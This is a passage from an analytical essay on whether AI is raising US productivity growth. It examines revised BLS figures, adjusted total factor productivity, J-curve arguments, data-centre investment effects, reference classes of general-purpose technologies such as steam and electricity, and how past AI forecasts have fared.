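| 2026, second quarter | 2.1% | −2.2% |
| 2026, third quarter | 4.9% | – |

A single quarter means little, because the figures are volatile and the Bureau keeps revising them. It first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, then cut the estimate to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported in June, and later raised it back to 0.8. It also raised its estimates for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent and for the third from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. The adjusted series was published in August, so it omits the strong third quarter and probably understates growth in the second.

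The two measures can differ so much partly because only one adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used. If a bakery gets more customers, the same staff might bake 110 loaves an hour instead of 100 by working harder and leaving the oven idle less often. Output per hour rises 10 percent without new equipment or methods, then falls back when the customers leave. Fernald (2012), in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*, built the San Francisco series to remove this effect by estimating changes in workers' effort and in how long machines run each week. The series also removes capital deepening.

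Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's figures divide growth in output per hour like this:

2.0 (output per hour) = 0.9 (more capital and skills per hour) + 1.5 (heavier use of workers and machines) − 0.4 (adjusted total factor productivity)

On these figures, heavier use accounts for three-quarters of the growth, and the underlying technology got slightly worse. A real decline is hard to believe in a year when AI improved rapidly. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they infer it mainly from changes in hours per employee, and errors in that estimate carry over into the technology figure. The negative figure is better evidence that technology has not yet produced a large gain than that it has declined.

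To argue that AI has achieved little, Frey compares headline productivity growth of 1.8 percent in late 2025 with 0.2 percent on the San Francisco measure. He describes both as labour productivity, but the second is total factor productivity. Some of the gap is therefore capital deepening, which does make workers more productive. If firms are buying computers and software to use AI, part of AI's benefit is in the capital deepening that his comparison leaves out.

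### When the pickup began

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, but mostly still to come.

The timing of recent productivity growth suggests that AI was not its main cause. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show output per hour growing at yearly rates of 4.1, 5.1 and 3.9 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, when fewer than one firm in twenty used AI. Growth then slowed to 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, while AI use rose. If AI were the main cause, we would expect growth to have risen along with AI use.

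Much of the growth in output per hour in 2023 was probably a recovery from the first two quarters of 2022, when it fell at annual rates of 4.9 and 2.9 percent after a surge in hiring. But a recovery can't easily explain why growth is still above 2 percent in 2026. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, described the trend as an emerging structural shift and named early effects of AI as one possible cause. A few months earlier, it had attributed the growth to the reversal of the post-pandemic slump.

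Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the productivity J-curve, thinks the pickup in productivity is the start of the gains from AI, and several pieces of evidence fit this view.

Firms are producing more with about the same labour. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not grow. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew at a 4.3 percent rate. However, any source of productivity growth, not just AI, would have the same effect, and so would firms working their existing staff harder.

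Second, the gains are largest in an industry that uses AI heavily. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. This may be a sign that using AI raises productivity, but the sector also makes AI. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Productivity can rise among the makers of a technology before it rises among the users, as it did with computers in the 1990s. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

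Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). These mentions are weaker evidence than the industry figures because executives have an incentive to tell investors that their AI spending is working.

A rough calculation suggests that AI could account for a good part of the pickup in productivity growth, but only on generous assumptions. By mid-2026 American workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2 percent of their working hours. If they turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour would be about 2.2 percent higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with a pickup of about 1 point. This assumes that workers judge their savings correctly and spend none of the time checking output, taking longer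 breaks or doing work that nobody needed. The timing also weakens the case for AI, because the savings were smallest in 2023, when productivity grew fastest.

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by two San Francisco Fed economists, compares today's data with the 1990s and uses a statistical model that divides history into long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the United States is in a high-growth period judging by labour productivity, and 21 percent judging by adjusted total factor productivity.

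They then ran the model on data that stopped in 1997. The signals were just as mixed as today's, with labour productivity again looking stronger, even though the computer boom had already started. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because their data had not yet been revised. Today's mixed figures therefore do not rule out a boom, but they are only weak evidence for one, because the comparison covers a single boom. We would also need to know how often the same mix of signals appeared and no boom followed.

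### Data centres, imported chips and free services

AI can also raise measured output before anyone gains from using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work and American-made equipment count as investment, which is part of GDP. In *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), the asset manager GSFM suspects that this explains much of the rise in output per hour, because AI investment adds to output but needs little labour.

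Suppose that businesses produce $25,000 billion of output with 250 billion hours of work, or $100 an hour. A data-centre boom then adds $250 billion of American production. If this production needs only 1 billion extra hours, output per hour becomes:

25,250 ÷ 251 = $100.60

Productivity has risen 0.6 percent, even if the data centres are still empty. If the extra production had needed 2.5 billion hours, output per hour would have stayed at $100. So investment raises productivity in this way only if the work it pays for produces more per hour than average, or if it keeps existing workers and machines busier. GSFM does not estimate how large the effect has been.

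The effect on growth is also temporary. In the example, spending another $250 billion the next year adds nothing to growth, because output per hour stays at $100.60. If the spending stopped, output per hour would fall back to $100. If data-centre construction levelled off but productivity growth continued at its recent pace, the investment explanation would therefore be much weaker.

Investment figures overstate how much AI is adding to GDP growth because they include imported chips. Statisticians add a $30,000 imported chip to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. If an American company designed the chip, its share of the price should in principle count as American output, and this output takes very few hours of work. The chip also adds to the American capital stock. Until firms use it to produce something they can sell, it raises capital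 input without raising output, which lowers measured total factor productivity.

Free services lead productivity statistics to understate AI's benefits. GDP counts what people pay, so a family that uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a medical letter adds almost nothing to it, however much they value the help. The chips and electricity used to serve the family still count as inputs. When an employee uses a free chatbot at work, the gain appears in the statistics if the firm sells more or needs fewer hours.

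Prices also complicate measurement. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI features. If statisticians treat such an increase as inflation when it reflects a better product, they understate output growth. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, and nobody has a good estimate of their total.

### Whether the lag argument can be refuted

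If productivity growth stays at its old rate until 2030, a believer in the J-curve can say that firms are still reorganising, and a sceptic can say that AI is a weak technology. Someone who expects explosive growth can say that AI does not yet replace enough workers for the acceleration to begin.

A flat series would change the odds between these explanations only a little. Suppose someone initially gives each a one-in-three chance, and thinks a flat series is 80 percent likely if AI is weak, 60 percent likely if firms are in a J-curve and 50 percent likely before an acceleration. After they see the flat series, the probabilities would be 42, 32 and 26 percent.

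Anyone can use the lag argument to excuse a disappointing figure if they leave the length of the lag open. If the lag is 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022, no result before 2062 could count against AI. The J-curve is a more specific theory, and economists can test some of its predictions much sooner.

Measured productivity growth falls below true growth only while uncounted investment, such as training, redesign and unrecorded software, grows faster than ordinary capital. If ordinary capital grows about as fast as output, then for measured growth to understate true growth by 1 percentage point a year, uncounted investment must rise by about 1 percent of output every year. Starting from 4 percent of output at the end of 2026, it would have to reach about 8 percent by the end of 2030 and 14 percent by the end of 2036. Each yearly increase would be roughly $300 billion in today's American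 economy.

Spending on that scale should show up in employees' time use, consultants' fees and surveys of managers. If it does not, a J-curve cannot explain why a large gain is missing from the statistics. A J-curve could explain a missing large gain for only a few years, but it could explain a missing gain of 0.1 points a year for decades, because uncounted investment would need to rise by only 0.1 percent of output each year.

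A second check is to compare early adopters with similar firms that waited. Firms that reorganised around generative AI in 2023 to 2025 should reach the rising part of the curve while the national figures are still flat. If by 2030 they are no more productive than the firms that waited, the delay is a poor explanation for the missing gains. Researchers would have to include firms that failed and allow for the tendency of well-run firms to adopt first.

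### What each view predicts for 2027 to 2030

None of the three groups has published a full set of predictions for these years, so most entries below are inferences from their forecasts and arguments. The labour share figures come from Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, which match the three views only roughly.

| | AI follows the earlier pattern | AI pays off sooner or for longer | AI is outside the class |
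| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AI's addition to yearly growth in total factor productivity** | 0.1 to 0.7 points | 0.2 to 0.8 points, rising towards 2030 | Little until AI replaces workers widely, then 2 points or more |
| **Spread across industries** | Mostly information and a few office-based services | From information to finance, professional services and research | All office work within a few years, then physical work |
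| **Change in the labour share by 2030** | Down less than 1 point | Down by up to 4 points | Down by as much as 15 points |
| **Results that would count against it** | Adjusted total factor productivity grows more than 2 percent a year, with gains in most industries | Industries that use AI heavily do no better than the rest, and research costs as much per discovery as before | AI does about 30 percent of the economy's tasks, but GDP grows less than 5 percent a year |

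National productivity figures will not separate the first two views by 2030. Since the start of 2024, quarterly growth in output per hour has typically been about 2 points away from its average. Over the 16 quarters from 2027 to 2030, and treating each quarter as independent, the typical error in the average is:

2 ÷ √16 = 0.5 percentage points

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would be undetectable with an error of that size, and an effect of 0.7 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Booms and recessions last longer than a quarter, so the true error is probably larger. An effect of 2 points or more would stand out. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly is a better way to test between the first two views, because looking at both in the same years removes much of the influence of the business cycle. The comparison should leave out the companies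 that make AI.

The third view is the hardest to test because most of its supporters forecast what will happen once AI can replace workers, without saying when that will be. Slow growth to 2030 would refute those who expect explosive growth this decade, but it would be little evidence against Davidson's forecast, which runs to 2100. The last entry in the table therefore compares growth with the amount of work AI does. If AI took over nearly a third of the economy's tasks and growth stayed ordinary, bottlenecks would be much stronger than this view's supporters expect.

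The labour share looks like the most direct sign that AI is replacing workers, and it is already falling. In the third quarter of 2026 workers in American business outside farming received 52.7 percent of output, the lowest figure since the Bureau's series began in 1947. (This measure is narrower than the one in the scenarios, where the labour share starts at about 60 percent, so only the changes are comparable.)

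The replacement of workers is probably not the main reason for the latest fall in the labour share, which is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tables from September show that in the second quarter, labour cost per unit rose at a yearly rate of 1.2 percent and prices at 7.4 percent. That difference alone would lower the share by about 0.8 percentage points in three months. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose at a yearly rate of 43 percent.

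AI may still have contributed to the fall in the labour share. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to raise overall inflation. A chip shortage can therefore move income from workers to owners without AI replacing anyone, though this effect should fade as suppliers catch up. If AI were replacing workers, the labour share would keep falling after prices had settled, and it would fall most in the industries where AI had taken over the most work.

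## How much a few past technologies can tell us

Before 2030, national productivity figures probably won't distinguish between the more modest forecasts, so forecasters will keep relying on earlier general-purpose technologies. These cases are imperfect evidence because there are few of them, economists chose them with hindsight, and several depended on one another.

### Three cases or sixteen

Steam, electricity and computers are the usual members of the class, but even the short list varies. Jovanovic and Rousseau named steam, electricity and information technology in a 2003 draft, then added the internal combustion engine in the 2005 version. Baily and colleagues list 16 technologies, adapted from a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The list runs from the domestication of plants to the internet, and includes writing, iron, printing and the three-masted sailing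 ship.

The length of the list matters when forecasters estimate the chance of something that has not happened before. A simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in s of n past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

None of the usual three technologies led to a growth explosion, so by Laplace's rule of succession the chance that AI will is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 1 in 5. With a longer list of 16, none of which led to one either, the chance is 1 in 18. A forecaster who switches from the short list to the long one cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds without learning anything about AI.

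However, farming, which is on the long list, may be an exception. Farming economies never grew by anything like 30 percent a year, but by Hanson's estimates they doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting economies. If that jump counts, the rule gives a chance of 2 ÷ 18, or 1 in 9. If the factory system, also on the list, counts as a second exception because it started industrial growth, the chance rises to 1 in 6, close to the answer from the short list.

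The rule's answer also depends heavily on its starting assumption that every frequency from never to always is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one with an explosion and one without. With only three real cases, the imaginary ones largely determine the answer. If the starting assumption had the same weight but put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent, the answer would be 0.02 ÷ 5, or 0.4 percent.

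Three cases also say little about the size of an ordinary effect. On Crafts's figures, steam added 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth, electricity 0.56, and information technology about 0.9 on average from 1974 to 2000. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If these were random draws from a bell curve, the 95 percent range for a fourth case would be:

0.57 ± 4.3 × 0.32 × √(1 + 1/3) = −1.0 to 2.2 percentage points

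A 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors on either side of the average when there are many cases, but 4.3 when there are only three. So even if AI is a general-purpose technology, these three cases can't rule out an effect of two percentage points a year.

### Chosen after they succeeded

Steam, electricity and computers are on every list of general-purpose technologies because they changed the economy. People forecasting AI's effect don't yet know whether it will do the same. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* gives hydrogen fuel cells as an example of a technology that had many of the same features but never became efficient enough to spread through the economy.

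A fairer reference class would include every technology that looked as promising at a similar stage as AI does now. Suppose half of them added 0.6 points a year to growth and the other half added nothing. The average would be 0.3 points, half the figure for the successful ones alone. Such a list would be hard to compile, because someone would have to judge how promising each technology looked at the time.

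This problem is probably less serious for AI than for most candidates. At least four in ten American workers already use generative AI for their jobs, so it has passed the point at which fuel cells failed. Wide use doesn't guarantee a large productivity gain, though.

Some definitions make the selection problem worse. Bekar and colleagues quote Jovanovic and Rousseau's description of a general-purpose technology as one "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Anyone who uses that definition to classify AI as a general-purpose technology has already assumed the effect they want to forecast.

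Bekar and colleagues leave economic effects out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. They look at what a technology makes possible, how widely people use it, whether it has close substitutes and whether it keeps improving from a crude start. Lasers qualify by these criteria, since shops, hospitals and astronomers all use them. But lasers fitted easily into the existing economy and did not disrupt it as a whole. A reference class that includes lasers therefore gives a lower and less certain forecast of AI's economic impact than one made up of steam, electricity and computers.

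### Whether the concept is useful

David and Wright worried in 1999 that the concept of a general-purpose technology was "getting out of hand". They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some of the technologies listed might be parts of deeper breakthroughs.

The economic historian Alexander Field questioned whether the concept is needed. In a 2011 book that Bekar and colleagues discuss, he pointed out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and a small effect. Bekar and colleagues reply that felt-tipped pens don't qualify because they have close substitutes. But Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, object that almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes. For example, British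 gas and electricity companies competed for household customers in the 1930s.

Even electricity's status as a general-purpose technology has been controversial. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and the later patents that cited them. Electrical patents received fewer citations than others, and from a narrower range of fields. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual criteria.

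Bekar and colleagues reply that citations are a poor measure of dependence. The inventor of a household appliance doesn't need to cite a patent on generating electricity, even though the appliance is useless without electricity. Moser and Nicholas also counted an improved electrical contact as a chemical invention because the improvement came from an alloy.

Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, used much broader data on American patents and measured them when they were granted, without relying on later citations. Electrical patents rose from about 2 percent of the total in 1860 to nearly 10 percent in 1930. He found that electricity met the criteria for a general-purpose technology, and that the spread of electrical inventions raised incomes and wages in American counties. This seems to answer Moser and Nicholas fairly well. However, Bekar and colleagues go further and argue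 that patent data can support classifying a technology as general-purpose but can never refute it. If economists accept only evidence in favour of including a technology, the list will tend to grow.

The most serious challenge for forecasting comes from *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014), which compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that its spread brought no general boost to productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou argue that this casts doubt on the whole theory of general-purpose technologies.

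Bekar and colleagues answer that only the early versions of the theory predicted a slowdown followed by a surge. In simulations of a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, the arrival of a general-purpose technology has no consistent effect on the growth rate, because several of these technologies are usually spreading at once and their effects often cancel out. But if no new ones arrive, growth slows and eventually stops, because the old ones can't be improved any further.

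This defence preserves the concept but makes it less useful for forecasting. AI could be a general-purpose technology and still leave growth at 2 percent a year, by replacing the fading gains from computers. What earlier technologies added to growth would then show how much of ordinary growth AI might supply, but not how far growth would rise above its usual rate.

### Cases that overlap

The cases on the long list are far from independent. Railways at first depended on steam engines, and the internet depends on computers. Mass production and electricity are separate entries, but both contributed to the American productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright note that the assembly line, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing all spread alongside the electric motor, and that each might count as a general-purpose technology. They group all three under electricity,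 partly to keep their account simple.

Some cases could also be split into more than one technology. Nuvolari argues in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* that low-pressure and high-pressure steam engines looked alike but relied on different engineering knowledge. He blames the slow adoption of high-pressure engines in manufacturing more on engineers' resistance than on technical difficulties. Steam's development lasted well over a century, and many other inventions affected growth in that time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was due to steam.

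Overlap reduces how much can be learned from a list. If the outcomes of n cases have a correlation of r with one another, an average over them is only as reliable as an average over this many independent cases:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between cases is 0.5, three cases provide as much information as 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent ones, and sixteen provide as much as 16 ÷ 8.5 = 1.9. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the example shows that adding related technologies to the list helps much less than adding independent ones.

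Steam, electricity and computers all spread through economies that needed people for most work. If this is why their effects were modest, studying more technologies from such economies would not show us what happens when people are no longer needed for most work.

### Choosing a class and leaving it

Laplace's rule gives very different chances of a growth explosion, or a comparable jump in the growth rate, depending on the reference class, so each side can accuse the other of choosing the class that supports its view. People who expect explosive growth prefer to compare AI with farming and industry.

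| Reference class | Cases | Explosions or jumps | Chance for the next case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, electricity and computers | 3 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| The list of 16, counting farming as a jump | 16 | 1 | 1 in 9 |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 2 | 3 in 4 |

The last figure is the least trustworthy, since people chose farming and industry because growth rose. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* made the related point that calling Hanson's sequence of farming, industry and AI an outside view overstates the strength of the reasoning. The usual three technologies are also a weak basis for a forecast, but economists did not choose them for failing to cause a growth explosion.

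People also disagree about when a technology differs too much from earlier ones to be grouped with them. An unprecedented feature justifies excluding AI from the group only if it removes whatever kept the earlier technologies' effects modest. Those technologies had unprecedented features too, since electricity could carry power through a wire and computers could process information. Replacing workers might remove that limit, but AI still mostly assists them, so the change would come later.

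That date may be hard to identify. Bekar and colleagues say the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but they can't name the year it became one. AI could leave the class just as gradually. Without an agreed sign, people could insist that AI is still an ordinary member until growth has already accelerated, or declare that it has left whenever the historical forecast looks too low. They would need to agree on a measure in advance, such as the share of jobs that AI does without a person.

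### Combining two classes

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes can give weight to both. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that AI resembles technologies that add 1 percentage point a year to growth, and a 30 percent chance that it resembles changes that add 10 points. The mean is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 percentage points

The median is 1 point because more than half of the probability is on that outcome. The mean, 3.7 points, is a poor description of what will probably happen, because neither class implies growth at that rate. But the median would be 1 point whether the chance of the faster outcome were zero or 49 percent, so two forecasters can report the same median and disagree widely about how likely that outcome is.

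Averaging growth rates also understates the expected size of the economy. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, the slower outcome makes the economy 1.8 times as large after twenty years, and the faster one makes it 9.6 times as large:

0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 9.6 = 4.1 times as large

Steady growth at the average rate of 5.7 percent would make it only 3.0 times as large. Because growth compounds, the faster outcome influences the average more over time.

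The result depends on the weights, and past cases provide little basis for choosing them. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one class to the other changes the mean by 0.9 points. Kokotajlo objects to choosing such weights by intuition and then treating the result as if research on forecasting supported it. The calculation can still show how much of a disagreement comes from the weights. If two people accept both classes, but one puts 5 percent on the faster class and the other puts 30 percent, their mean forecasts would be 1.45 and 3.7 points.

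### How recent forecasts have fared

The comparison between computers and electricity is one of the few outside views of economic growth old enough to test. David published it in 1990, and the productivity surge associated with computers began about five years later. In 1999, he and Wright noted that computers had spread through American business in the 1980s at almost the same pace as electric motors through factories at the start of the twentieth century, but warned that the match might be a coincidence. They thought the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge was inevitable or how long it would last.

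Forecasts about AI itself have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of his results. His own forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's.

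| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
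| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

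These results are not a clean test of the outside view, because Todd did not sort the forecasts by method. But he explains that he often chose a figure halfway between AI's faster progress in 2024 and the older trend, because he didn't know which would continue. The faster trend did, so giving weight to a longer history made his forecasts worse. It would have helped if the acceleration had been temporary.

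Long-range forecasts have also changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between surveys a year apart. They note that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show which methods are reliable.

Forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities and revenue without underestimating its effect on growth. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if forecasters had expected half as much, the difference would be too small to change growth noticeably. AI that scores well on a mathematics test also affects output only after it is built into products and businesses adopt them and reorganise their work. In Todd's results, the forecast for the share of work tasks done with AI was more accurate than the forecasts for test scores,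 and the forecast for GDP and employment was right.

That correct forecast only weakly supports the historical class, because Todd also expected little effect on the economy by now, even though he thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Later growth depends partly on AI's capabilities, which help determine how much work it can do. In the task formula, if AI helps with 1.4 times as many tasks as a forecaster expected, a forecast of 0.7 points a year becomes about 1 point. The error would be much larger if the extra capability let AI replace workers in tasks the forecaster had treated as bottlenecks.
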